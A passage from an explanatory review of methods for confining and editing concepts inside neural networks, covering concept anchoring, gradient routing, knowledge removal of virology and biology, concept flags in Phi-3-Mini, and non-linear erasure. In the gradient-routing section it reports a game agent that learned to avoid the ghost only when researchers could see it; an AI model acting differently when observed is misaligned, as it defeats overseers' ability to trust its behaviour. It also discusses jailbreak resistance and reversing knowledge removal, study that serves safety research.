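They therefore added both repulsion penalties. One pushes every colour off the first dimension in either direction, and the other pushes colours away from −*v*, where cyan had settled. Neither uses labels, so both also act on red, which carried no label 92% of the time. The order in which the penalties dominated therefore mattered. Strong repulsion early in training cleared the dimension, and the anchor penalty then took over and moved red into it.

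In the network they reported, zeroing the weights now raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan, lime, purple, black, grey and white unchanged. They had expected an error of 1/3 because they assumed red would turn into a random colour. If each of the random colour's three values is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its squared difference from red's value averages 1/3, and so does the error. But this is an average over many possible colours, and any one network always turns red into the same colour.

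Suppression in the repaired network raised red's error by only 0.21. Any neutral grey would give an error of at least about 0.22 for red, so the output must have kept some reddish tint.

Besides the repulsion penalties, the repaired networks had five dimensions in the middle layer instead of the earlier networks' four, and two hidden layers instead of one in both the encoder and the decoder. The fifth dimension gave the other colours more room away from red's axis. None of the paper's experiments used five dimensions without repulsion, so they don't show how much of the repair came from the repulsion penalties.

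The weight edit was also less reliable across training runs. Its R² averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, although the reported network scored 0.98. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation to the rescaling, which sends the edited activation in a direction that nobody chose. Fraser later reported in his progress notes on the Manifund funding page *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* that redirecting the deleted concept to a chosen target solved the problem.

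The edits can also remove a concept that needs more than one dimension. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vibrant colours to two dimensions, without anchoring red, and then suppressed both. The colours lost their hue and turned greyish. Errors rose by 0.14 for lime and up to 0.26 for cyan, while black, grey and white stayed the same.

The paper doesn't test whether a direction for red could be found and suppressed in an autoencoder trained without anchoring. Finding one would probably be easy in such a small network, since averaging the activations of a few reds might be enough. The colour experiments are good evidence that people can edit a concept after anchoring it, but they don't show that the editing depended on anchoring.

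### Anchoring red in a transformer

In July 2026 Fraser began to test the method in small transformers, still using colours. *SCA2*, the project's code repository, explains that a failure in a language model could be due to the method or to some other problem in training.

The transformers learned to complete colour-mixing equations such as "red + blue = purple". The language had 216 colours, one for each combination of six levels of red, green and blue. Fraser had also tried 27 colours, but that grid was too coarse to express the mixtures properly. The network received only a token for each colour, not its levels. Linear probes could still recover the levels from the token vectors it had learned, so training on equations alone had produced a map of the colours.

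The residual stream in these transformers had 64 dimensions, and the network again rescaled its activations to length 1. Without anchoring, every colour was nearly perpendicular to every axis, as one would expect of random directions. In 64 dimensions, the typical size of *h·v* for a random direction is 1/√64, or about 0.13, compared with 0.5 in four dimensions. Anchoring could therefore put red on an axis without moving much else.

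The labels were as rare and noisy as before, but each now applied to a whole equation without indicating which token was the red one. About 0.12% of the equations had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of those, and the ten reddest colours for 85%.

Fraser first applied the anchor penalty equally to every position in a labelled equation. Red moved to its axis, but the other colours moved with it, and even the activations at the plus and equals signs lined up with the axis whenever the equation contained red. Adding repulsion separated the colours again. Applying the anchor penalty only at the first colour in the equation worked better, but that isn't practical for ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance which token holds the concept.

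He then tried mellowmax pooling, which replaces the average penalty over positions with a soft minimum. If the anchor penalties at *n* positions are *d*₁ to *dₙ*, the pooled penalty is

−(1/ω) ln[(e^(−ω*d*₁) + … + e^(−ω*dₙ*)) / *n*].

A larger ω brings the pooled penalty closer to the smallest of the tokens' penalties. If one of five tokens has a penalty of 0.1 and the others have a penalty of 1, setting ω = 5 gives about 96% of the pull to the token already closest to the anchor, whereas a plain average gives each token 20%. In Fraser's transformers, the pull concentrated on the red token, whichever side of the plus sign it was on. However, only the softest pooling he tried kept the colours properly graded by redness in every run.

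Transformers trained with and without anchoring differed in accuracy by at most 0.02. Fraser also looked for the strength at which anchoring starts to reduce accuracy, and says on Manifund that his main experiments were well below it. He wrote down the hypotheses for all six anchoring experiments before running them, and reports that several failed. Tuning was a little simpler than in the autoencoders because the anchor penalty's strength could stay constant throughout training. The repulsion penalty still needed a schedule, since a constant penalty with the same total strength lost the grading.

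These results concern where red ends up, and when Fraser reported them he had not yet tried to suppress or otherwise edit red in a transformer. He expects suppression to make the answers nearly random for equations that involve red and to leave the others unchanged. He also plans to anchor a mixing operation instead of a colour, and to test whether suppression can stop a transformer from completing an equation while leaving it able to judge whether a finished one is true. He plans to compare the method with gradient routing as well.

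### From colours to language

The autoencoder is easy to edit because its decoder receives only the four or five numbers in the middle layer. In the main experiment, that layer was a vector of four numbers with a fixed length, which can only just hold three colour values, so there was no room for a second copy of red and no way around the edit. Transformers have room for the second copy that worried Ye and Cui, and Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that a transformer might bypass an anchor through its residual connections.

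Even when red sits exactly on its axis at one position, later layers can obtain the same information from elsewhere, for example by attending to another token. Fraser has pointed out that a language with one token per concept is not a good test of a transformer, because the colours are already readable before the first layer. He has trained transformers on colours spelled out over several tokens, but without anchoring.

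Colours are also easier to label than text. People can write down a formula for redness, and when the random labels missed pure red, they nearly always fell on a similar colour. Mistakes in labelling text are more likely to follow a pattern. If an automatic labeller confused deception with fiction, a penalty meant to anchor deception would pull fiction towards the same place. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest starting with weak penalties on every token of a labelled passage, and they concede that language may need labels on a larger share of the examples.

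*SCA2* makes the stronger claim that people can use the geometry to calculate limits on an edit's side effects before they run it. They can calculate how far suppression will move an activation, but they can do the same for any direction, including one found after training. Anchoring with repulsion can reduce how far suppression moves the activations of other concepts, by making *h·v* small for them.

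How far an activation moves is also not the same as how much the output changes. For colours, Fraser and Wielopolski assumed that the decoder was roughly linear, and the high R² suggests this was close enough. In a transformer, the edited activation goes through further layers, where a small change can be enough to switch the model from one word to another.

A language model has thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated concepts are much less likely to share an axis by accident than they are in four dimensions. But cyan shared red's axis because it was red's opposite, and pairs such as praise and criticism might do the same however many dimensions there are. Nobody knows how many concepts can be anchored in one network. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that adding more anchors will eventually make the penalties compete with each other and with the task.

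Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research group Timaeus and used to employ Fraser, recommended the project for funding but warned him not to wait too long before moving on to small language models. He also doubted that it made sense to target a concept as abstract as deception early on. Fraser replied that he would finish the colour experiments first, so that a failure would be easy to interpret, and then anchor sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model.

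## Can a concept be confined by controlling what each example updates?

Gradient routing lets examples of a concept update only a reserved part of the network, whereas Sparse Concept Anchoring uses a penalty to pull activations into place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and tried it on image networks, language models and a small game-playing agent.

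### One line of code

For each training example, backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would change the error. It starts at the output and goes back through the layers, and the numbers it computes are the gradients. Training then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing multiplies some of the gradients by a mask on their way back, and the mask depends on the example. Cloud and colleagues do this with one line of code per layer:

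`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's activation, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. Suppose the activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the mask is (1, 0).

1. On the way forward, the first number is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the second is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The next layer receives (0.8, 0.6), as it would without the mask.
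2. On the way back, say that the gradients for the two numbers are −0.5 and −0.3, so raising either number would reduce the error. The mask changes them to −0.5 and 0.
3. The weights that produce the first number change so as to raise it. The weights that produce the second learn nothing from this example.

A mask value between 0 and 1 slows learning, and a negative value reverses it, so the weights get worse at the example.

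The layers after the mask learn from the example as usual. In a transformer, if only one layer is masked, the next layer could still learn to write the concept into another dimension of the residual stream, which is a reason to mask many layers in a row.

### California in one dimension

Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", masks on layers 6 to 18 blocked the gradients for every dimension of the residual stream except one. This required no labelling, because the next token is already in the text.

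A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final activation with a vector for that token. After training, the researchers ranked the tokens by how closely their vectors aligned with the chosen dimension. "California" came first, followed by other spellings of it and then "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". "Sacramento" was ninth. The masks had not singled out any of these other places. The top 300 also included "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", but there were so many foreign countries and cities among them that the dimension seems to represent places in general as much as California.

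To steer the model, they added −30 to this dimension after layer 10. The number is negative because California ended up at the negative end of the axis. Like concept whitening, routing fixes which dimension to edit but not which values indicate that the concept is present, so whoever edits the model has to find that out after training.

The evidence that steering worked consists of ten short texts, five with the edit and five without. Four of the edited texts mention California, and none of the unedited ones do. One edited text begins, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." Another lists the education budgets of various states. The edited text that doesn't mention California is about the nervous system. Cloud and colleagues give no score for how often the edit worked or how much it harmed the writing. They also didn't suppress the dimension to see whether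 the model would stop mentioning California.

It also isn't clear how much of the model's information about California was in that dimension. The masks applied only where "California" was the next word. Everywhere else, including the rest of a sentence about California, training could store information about the state in any dimension. The chosen dimension may therefore mostly represent "the next word is California". An ordinary language model already has a direction for that, the vector it uses to score the word. Adding that vector to the residual stream should also make the word more likely, without special training, but Cloud and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

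### Who teaches a dimension and what it can represent

Cloud and colleagues tested confinement more strictly with handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder that turns each image into 32 numbers and back. Images of 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. If the confinement worked, this decoder should fail on 0 to 4. The table gives its average error per pixel.

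| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate main decoders for 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, no penalties, images of 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Routing worked only in combination with the penalties, chiefly one that pushes the 32 numbers towards zero. This is because a mask controls which examples update a dimension, but the dimension may still represent features those examples share with others. In the last row, an autoencoder trained without any 0s or 4s could still encode them well enough to reconstruct them, presumably because digits share strokes and curves. The penalty discouraged either half from encoding more than it needed.

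The researchers found a similar split in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, but its accuracy fell considerably, apparently because of routing itself. They did not edit the separated halves of either network to change its output.

### Steering an agent with a gate

Cloud and colleagues did measure an activation edit in a small game. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and they wanted it to go to the diamond. In most episodes they could see only that it had reached one of the two. The agent's network had a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate *g* between 0 and 1 that mixed them:

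output = *g* × (diamond module) + (1 − *g*) × (ghost module)

The agent received the same reward for reaching either square. When the researchers could see which square it had reached, only the matching module learned from the episode, and an extra term in the objective trained the gate to select that module. In all other episodes, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers clamped *g* to 1.

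When the researchers had a 5% chance of being able to identify each square, the clamped agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much information. One of those methods rewarded the agent for reaching any square unless the researchers could see that it was the ghost. That agent learned to avoid the ghost when the researchers could see it, and otherwise to visit it if it was closer than the diamond. The clamped agent had a milder fault. It walked onto the ghost if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

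The researchers also trained the network with the gate but without routing, and its modules did not reliably specialise. This is better evidence than the California texts because it suggests that routing made the edit work. The game is still very simple, with two behaviours and a module for each. Cloud and colleagues warn that clamping the gate makes one module act in situations that the other used to handle, and that it may not have learned how to act in them.

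### Deleting the region

Most of their experiments on language models delete the routed region instead of steering with it, using a procedure they call Expand-Route-Ablate. First they add neurons to the MLPs, the parts of each transformer layer that process each token separately. They then train the model with masks so that examples of the concept mainly update the new neurons. Finally they delete those neurons and briefly retrain the model on other text to repair the damage.

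Deleting an MLP neuron has the same immediate effect as clamping its activation to zero, because either way the neuron writes nothing to the residual stream. So the results before the repair also show what a temporary edit would do.

In one experiment, a 28-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories, and the target was every story that mentioned trees or forests. Deleting the added neurons had almost no effect in a control model trained without routing, so the routing had put something important in them. But the deletion also damaged the routed model's writing. Cloud and colleagues gave two models the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree." A model trained without any tree stories continued fluently with a story about an oak tree called Bob who goes to the shop for thread. The model with the deleted neurons, even after its repair, wrote "So one day it got a yummy"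 and continued in a similar way.

They then tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.939 on general text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose about fivefold on the biology texts and sevenfold on general text. An operator who switched off the neurons for a single request would get a model that was worse at general text as well as hazardous biology.

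The deletion became selective only after further training. The researchers retrained the model for 32 steps on general text, then for 20 steps on two biology texts, to see whether the knowledge would come back. Afterwards, the loss was 0.032 above its original level on general text and 0.182 above it on biology, which raises perplexity by about 3% and 20%. The gap was nearly as large when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had not simply lost those words. But some of the gap may come from the retraining itself, because a model that the deletion had damaged evenly would also recover faster on general text if most of the retraining used general text.

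### Practising without the region

Later versions of the method avoid this damage by training the network to work without the reserved region. A similar remedy for concept bottleneck models is to practise corrections during training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some MLP neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) for the target. On examples labelled as unrelated to the target, the method sets the reserved weights to zero in the forward pass, so the rest of the network has to work without them. On examples of the target, the whole network runs, but training updates only the reserved weights.

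Selective gradient masking also prevents weight updates that the original method missed. An MLP has one set of weights that produces its neurons' activations and another that uses those activations to compute what the MLP adds to the residual stream. The original method's mask on the activations blocks updates to the first set but not the second. Selective gradient masking runs backpropagation normally, then sets the gradients to zero for all the weights that shouldn't be updated.

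Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and compared it with models trained on filtered data. One filter left out articles classified as biology, and a stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows the compute penalty for each method. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5% of the compute, and a negative penalty means the model did better than an ordinary one.

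| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The masked model lost the most biology knowledge and only a little on other subjects, whereas the 0.7-billion-parameter model had collapsed generally. The removal was also hard to reverse. Bringing biology back to normal took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 50 for a method that removes knowledge after ordinary training.

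But these experiments only delete weights and don't steer the model towards biology. The strict version would be a poor choice for steering because its penalty on biology was 85% even before the deletion, so there was little knowledge to switch on. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology texts update some of the shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the deletion then removed somewhat less (88%).

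### Modules with a switch

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did test an edit that people can turn on and off. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large core MLP and a small extra module for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is

core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

where *h* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Setting *m* to 0 in the finished model is a zero ablation of the module's output.

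In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A batch of virology papers always updated the virology module and updated the shared weights half the time, so the confinement was deliberately loose. The model sometimes processed general text with a random module switched on, so that the shared weights would work with or without a module.

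Roland and colleagues found that switching modules off approximated training separate models on filtered data. Gradually raising one module's *m* from 0 to 1 restored performance in its domain to that of an ordinary model and left performance on general text unchanged. The California experiment lacked this kind of measurement. Several modules could be on at once without interfering with each other, although the model had never trained with all of them on together.

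In a smaller test on children's stories, switching off the module for one topic left the model as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen those stories scored 65% on the same measure, because most of what it takes to write one story carries over to another, so the 61% score does not indicate a weak edit. The gap between scores on removed and retained domains grew as Roland and colleagues increased the model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

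Gradient routing may not be necessary for such a switch. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each domain. With complete labels and one add-on active, this worked about as well as GRAM, but it got worse when several add-ons were active. Both methods control whole fields of knowledge through modules of about 49 million parameters, which is much coarser than changing one number. The researchers judged both methods by loss, not by what the models wrote. They also don't know whether the separation would remain after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

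### Absorption

If every example of a concept is labelled, developers can remove the concept by leaving those examples out of training. Gradient routing has its largest advantage when many examples are unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues propose a mechanism for this called absorption. The labelled examples create features in the reserved region, and these features also help with prediction on unlabelled examples of the same concept. This makes the errors on those examples smaller, so training does less to create the same features elsewhere in the network.

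The words that clustered around "California" fit this account, but they are weak evidence for it. Language models tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so if "California" had a high value on a dimension, "Oregon" probably would too. Finding out whether the model had also learned about Oregon elsewhere would require removing the dimension and testing what was left.

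The children's stories are a better test. Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the tree stories and treated the rest as ordinary. At every level short of complete labelling, Expand-Route-Ablate removed more than filtering did, but it also did more damage to performance on the other stories. They compared it with DEMix, in which each story passes through either a tree module or an ordinary one, never both. Removing DEMix's tree module failed unless every tree story was labelled. This is expected under absorption, because an unlabelled tree story never runs through the tree module and so can't use what the module has learned.

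Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a concept a model learns outside the reserved region. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and then removed Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled text. They call this share leakage, a different use of the term from the extra information in a labelled concept. It was larger in smaller models. Spanish is easy to isolate, though, because so many of its words never occur in English.

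Shilov and colleagues also looked at the gradients. With the masks switched off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did, which supports the idea that unlabelled examples use the reserved region. The evidence that the network doesn't learn the concept elsewhere is weaker, because the remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They suspect that the direction of these updates matters more than their size. They had trained the model with every Spanish text labelled, so this test doesn't show how absorption starts when labels are missing.

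GRAM had a similar advantage when half its training data had no labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed domains, where an ordinary model scores 1, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly.

Absorption has a drawback for editing concepts because the trainer doesn't choose which other concepts are absorbed. Cloud and colleagues picked out only the word "California", but the dimension also absorbed Texas, Japan and Harvard. Suppressing that dimension to keep a model from writing about California might also make the model worse at writing about Texas.

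## Can a trained language model be taught to rely on an editable feature?

A trained language model already represents familiar concepts somewhere in its activations. If developers retrain it to write a label for dogs into a reserved dimension, the model can satisfy the training loss by writing the right value there while still computing with its old representation. Editing the label would then not change its behaviour. Gradient routing limits where a network first learns a concept, so it doesn't help if the model has already learned it.

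Ye and Cui thought a useless label of this kind was the reasonable thing to expect. But when they retrained Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to write labels for five concepts, they report that it came to depend on the labels.

### Installing the flags

The five concepts were dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. For each one, Ye and Cui reserved between one and four neighbouring dimensions of the residual stream to act as a flag. A flag should hold a fixed positive value when the model's reply requires knowledge of the concept, and zero when it doesn't. The flags take up 16 dimensions in total, the same ones at all 32 layers.

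Other language models wrote the training data, about 100 million tokens in 50,000 texts. Ye and Cui assigned each text a random subset of the five concepts and told the model to write something that required knowledge of them. A text about the world's most popular domestic pet counts as a dog text even if the word "dog" never appears. Random assignment also keeps dogs, for example, from appearing mostly alongside food, since that kind of overlap can distort a post hoc direction.

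The training had two stages:

1. For the first 5,000 steps, Ye and Cui wrote the correct values into the flags themselves, at every layer, while the model trained on predicting text. The model could learn to use the flags before it had to produce them.
2. They then stopped supplying the values and added a position loss, which penalises flags that differ from their targets. They raised the weight of this loss, λ, gradually.

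If *h* is the value in a flag dimension and *t* is its target, the position loss is the average of (*h* − *t*)² over the 16 dimensions and all the layers. The total loss is the usual next-token prediction loss plus λ times the position loss. Suppose only the dog flag should be on, and its four dimensions have a target of 2. If the model writes 1.5 into each of them at one layer and 0 into the other twelve dimensions, the position loss at that layer is 4 × 0.5² / 16, or about 0.06.

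Ye and Cui applied the position loss only to the model's replies, but the retrained model's flags also became active while it processed the user's question. When they entered "Where should I take my dog hiking?", the flags for dogs and animals became active at the part about the dog, and the others stayed near zero. The flags were reliable from layer 5 onwards. They were less reliable in earlier layers, presumably because those layers did not yet represent what the text was about.

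### Switching the flags by hand

Ye and Cui tested whether the model used the flags by clamping them at every layer while it generated its replies, so that no later layer could restore the old values. They printed the beginnings of eight replies, two without clamping and six with it.

| Request | Forced on | Forced off | What the reply was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funny story | – | – | An inventor who wants to translate birdsong |
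| A funny story | Animals, dogs | – | A dog called Rover who hides toys |
| A funny story | Animals | Dogs | An owl who tells stories about a squirrel |
| A funny story | Programming, animals, dogs | – | A dog called Barkley who learns to code |
| Its favourite animal | – | – | Dogs |
| Its favourite animal | Food | Animals | Cooking |
| Its favourite animal | Programming | Animals | Recursion, a programming technique |
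| Its favourite animal | Animals, dogs | – | Dogs |

The replies are fluent, and the forced concepts shape the whole story rather than just being mentioned in it. The answers about cooking and recursion are the most striking because the flags overrode an explicit question about animals.

Ye and Cui call the control "near-total", but they give no success rates. Their appendix adds only the four replies about favourite animals, and nobody seems to have published a measurement since. They don't explain how they chose the examples, so readers can't tell whether clamping a flag works 99% of the time or 60%. They also didn't measure how much clamping harms the model's writing, or compare clamping with adding a post hoc direction in the original Phi-3-Mini.

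The examples are better evidence that the flags can turn a concept on than that they can turn one off. Whenever Ye and Cui forced one flag off, they forced another on. The model may have talked about recursion because the programming flag was on, and many animal stories have no dog in them anyway. A cleaner test of removal would force the animal flag off, leave the other flags alone, and ask the model for its favourite animal.

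### Did the old representation disappear?

If the model had moved a concept into its flag, the concept should be harder to read from the other 3,056 dimensions than it was before. Ye and Cui tested this with linear probes at layer 10, using the average activation over each reply. They trained one set of probes on all 3,072 dimensions of the original model and another on the retrained model's 3,056 non-flag dimensions. They added finance as a control because it had no flag.

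| Concept | Drop in points | Original model | Retrained model, without flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 10.4 | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance | 1.6 | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The drop was much larger for the five concepts than for finance, so the retraining had an effect specific to them. But a lot of information remained. Ye and Cui don't report what accuracy a probe would get by guessing. If it is 50%, the average advantage over guessing fell from 32.3 points to 21.9, so about two thirds of it remained. For cats only about a third remained, and for programming about nine tenths. The model still had a second copy of programming, yet forcing the programming flag on produced a story about code. Ye and Cui conclude only that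 the model has begun to erode its earlier representations.

The flags may not have caused all of the drop. The comparison model was the original Phi-3-Mini, not one retrained on the same 50,000 texts without flags. Those texts were full of dogs, cats and food, and retraining on them could have changed how the model represents these concepts even without flags. Finance is a weak control for this because the texts were not designed to be about finance. A linear probe's accuracy can also drop when the model still represents the concept, but in a form the probe can't read.

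A probe can also detect information that the model does not use. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing everything about a concept that a linear probe could use, tested this kind of erasure on BERT, an older language model. Linear probes detected a word's part of speech best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing it had only a mild effect on BERT's predictions until layer 8, and the largest effect was at layer 11. The information that probes still found in Phi-3-Mini may therefore have influenced the output a great deal or not at all. One way to test this would be to leave the flags alone and suppress whatever the probes detect in the other dimensions. If the model still wrote about dogs as readily as before, the leftover copy would not matter.

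### Why the model relied on the flags

Ye and Cui attribute the result to the limited room in the residual stream. Once a flag reliably supplies a concept, a second copy takes up space that could hold something else, so training on next-token prediction gradually removes the copy and the model has to use the flag. They expect the same to happen with any training signal that reliably supplies a feature at a fixed location.

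They stress that nothing in the training required the model to use the flags. That is hard to reconcile with the first stage, which they describe as intended to build dependence on them. In that stage, the flags contained information that the model often had no other way to get. Only the reply in each training dialogue had to involve the assigned concepts, so the request could be as vague as "Tell me a funny story". If the assigned concept was dogs, the dog flag was the only sign at the first word of the reply that the story would be about a dog. Using the flag made the next words easier to predict, so training favoured using it even if the model kept a perfect copy of its own representation of dogs.

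This could explain most of the eight replies without appealing to efficiency. Clamping the flags after training is the same operation as supplying their values in the first stage, when the model trained for 5,000 steps to write text that matched those values. The replies about cooking and recursion go slightly beyond what the model was trained to do, because the flags contradicted the question, whereas in training they always matched the text.

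If a flag makes the old copy of a concept unnecessary, there is less training pressure to keep that copy, but this alone doesn't create pressure to delete it. Something would have to displace it, such as other features competing for the same space. Five concepts occupy very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions, so the pressure to displace them is probably weak, which would fit the partial drop in the probe results. One test would be to skip the first stage and train with the position loss alone. If efficiency is enough, the model should still come to depend on the flags. Ye and Cui don't report such a run.

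They offer one other piece of evidence that space is scarce, which is that reserving more dimensions increases the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Dimensions reserved | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.04 | – |
| 16 | 11.16 | 1% |
| 64 | 12.04 | 9% |
| 128 | 12.22 | 11% |

Reserving more dimensions made the model worse, but not at a steady rate. Going from 16 to 64 dimensions added 0.88 to the perplexity, and going from 64 to 128 added only 0.18. If the model needed the space in every dimension, one would expect reserving the last 64 to raise perplexity at least as much as reserving the 48 before them. Some of the increase may instead come from retraining the model on synthetic texts and then testing it on Wikipedia.

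Whatever its cause, the drop in performance matters to anyone who wants to control more than a few concepts. The five flags used about three dimensions each. At that rate, 128 dimensions would hold about 40 concepts, and the model would be 11% worse by this measure.

### Concepts without a direction

Ye and Cui could design each concept to be on or off in a fixed place. A concept that a model has learned by itself may not have such a simple form, and an edit along a direction can then miss it entirely. For example, a hypothetical model could represent each short review with two numbers. The first is 1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one. The second is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

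| Review | Activation | Is it praise? |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1, 1) | Yes |
| "not bad" | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| "bad" | (−1, 1) | No |
| "not good" | (1, −1) | No |

Praise and criticism both have an average activation of (0, 0). The usual method for finding a post hoc direction is to subtract one average from the other, which here gives zero and leaves no direction to suppress. Yet a later layer can easily identify praise by whether the two numbers have the same sign.

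The two numbers together determine whether the text is praise, so an editor who wants to hide praise from every later computation has to overwrite one of them. Setting the second to 0 works, because "good" and "not good" then look the same. But this also destroys the information about negation, which the model needs for other things.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, make a general argument of this kind about harmful content in language models. They call an intervention faithful if it acts on the intended concept. A faithful edit that erases harmful concepts should therefore stop harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompt as well as familiar ones. They argue that when the concepts are linear, harmful ones can be erased this way without making the model less useful, but that this is infeasible in the general non-linear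 setting, where harmful and harmless concepts can be entangled.

This can't be true in every case where later layers are non-linear. Suppose that one number holds the concept and nothing else, and a second number is independent of it. Overwriting the first with a constant hides the concept from any classifier, however complicated, and leaves the second intact. How much other information an edit has to remove depends on how the network has stored the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out the most information that can survive when an edit removes a concept completely. In the reviews example, half of the information can survive. The paper also gives a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but it assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that the editor knows how common each one is, which is hard to estimate from little data.

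Non-linear erasure is still hard in practice. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) hid concepts from particular non-linear classifiers, but other kinds of non-linear classifier could still find them. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) uses a classifier to find changes that remove the concept, and restricts those changes to the region of activation space that natural inputs occupy. The restriction is meant to protect the other information in the activation. Avitan and Goldberg tested the method in 119 settings, including 13 language models, and report the best results so far on non-linear erasure. The more recent *MUtE* (2026) still calls general non-linear erasure an open challenge. It also observes that modern text encoders often represent concepts as linear directions, so the reviews may be an unusually difficult case.

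### Naming the concept before answering

Yang and colleagues' method, Concept Concentration, keeps the erasure linear and changes the model instead. They rewrite the fine-tuning data so that each reply starts with explicit reasoning. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* describes the model as first identifying the concept behind a request, then evaluating whether it is harmful, and only then composing a response. In an invented example, the reply to a question about storing bleach might begin by noting that the topic is household chemicals and that safe storage is harmless, and then give the advice.

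The reviews show why this could help. A model that has to state whether a review is praise before it does anything else must compute that verdict explicitly. If it stores the verdict as a third number, 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, then "good" becomes (1, 1, 1) and "not good" becomes (1, −1, −1). The average for praise is now (0, 0, 1) and the average for criticism is (0, 0, −1), which gives a clear direction to suppress without changing the information about words and negation. Yang and colleagues similarly report that in real models the reasoning simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless representations, which makes linear erasure more effective.

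But the first two numbers still determine whether the review is praise, and a later layer could recompute it from them. As with the flags, removing the simple copy changes the behaviour only if the model relies on it. In a language model, the verdict also stays in the text the model has just written, where later tokens can attend to it.

Yang and colleagues therefore judge the method by the models' behaviour. They tested it with several intervention methods and model architectures, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeded significantly less often. This was true for both familiar kinds of jailbreak and kinds outside the training distribution. The second result is more informative, because a model could resist familiar jailbreaks by learning their surface features. The models also remained good at ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding.

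This is firmer evidence than Ye and Cui's sample replies because it covers success rates, side effects and more than one model. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the edit rather than the training. A model that has learned to check each request for harm before answering should refuse more harmful requests even without the edit. Separating the two effects requires training one copy of the model on the original data and another on the rewritten data, then testing each with and without the edit. If the edit lowers the jailbreak rate more in the copy trained on rewritten data, that would support the idea that the reasoning made the concept easier to erase.

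Mathematics and code are also a fairly easy test of selectivity, because few such questions look dangerous. An edit that removes too much would probably hurt performance mainly on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as which medicines are unsafe to combine.

Concept Concentration groups a concept more loosely than the flags do. It is meant to make the concept easier to separate, but it doesn't determine where in the activations the concept will be, so the editor still has to find a direction after training. Unlike the flags, it doesn't require anyone to reserve dimensions or choose their values.

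## What happens when a language model is trained with a concept layer from the start?

A language model trained with a concept layer from the start has no existing representations to displace when training begins, whereas the flags that Ye and Cui added to Phi-3-Mini had to displace representations it already had. The main example is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The startup Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

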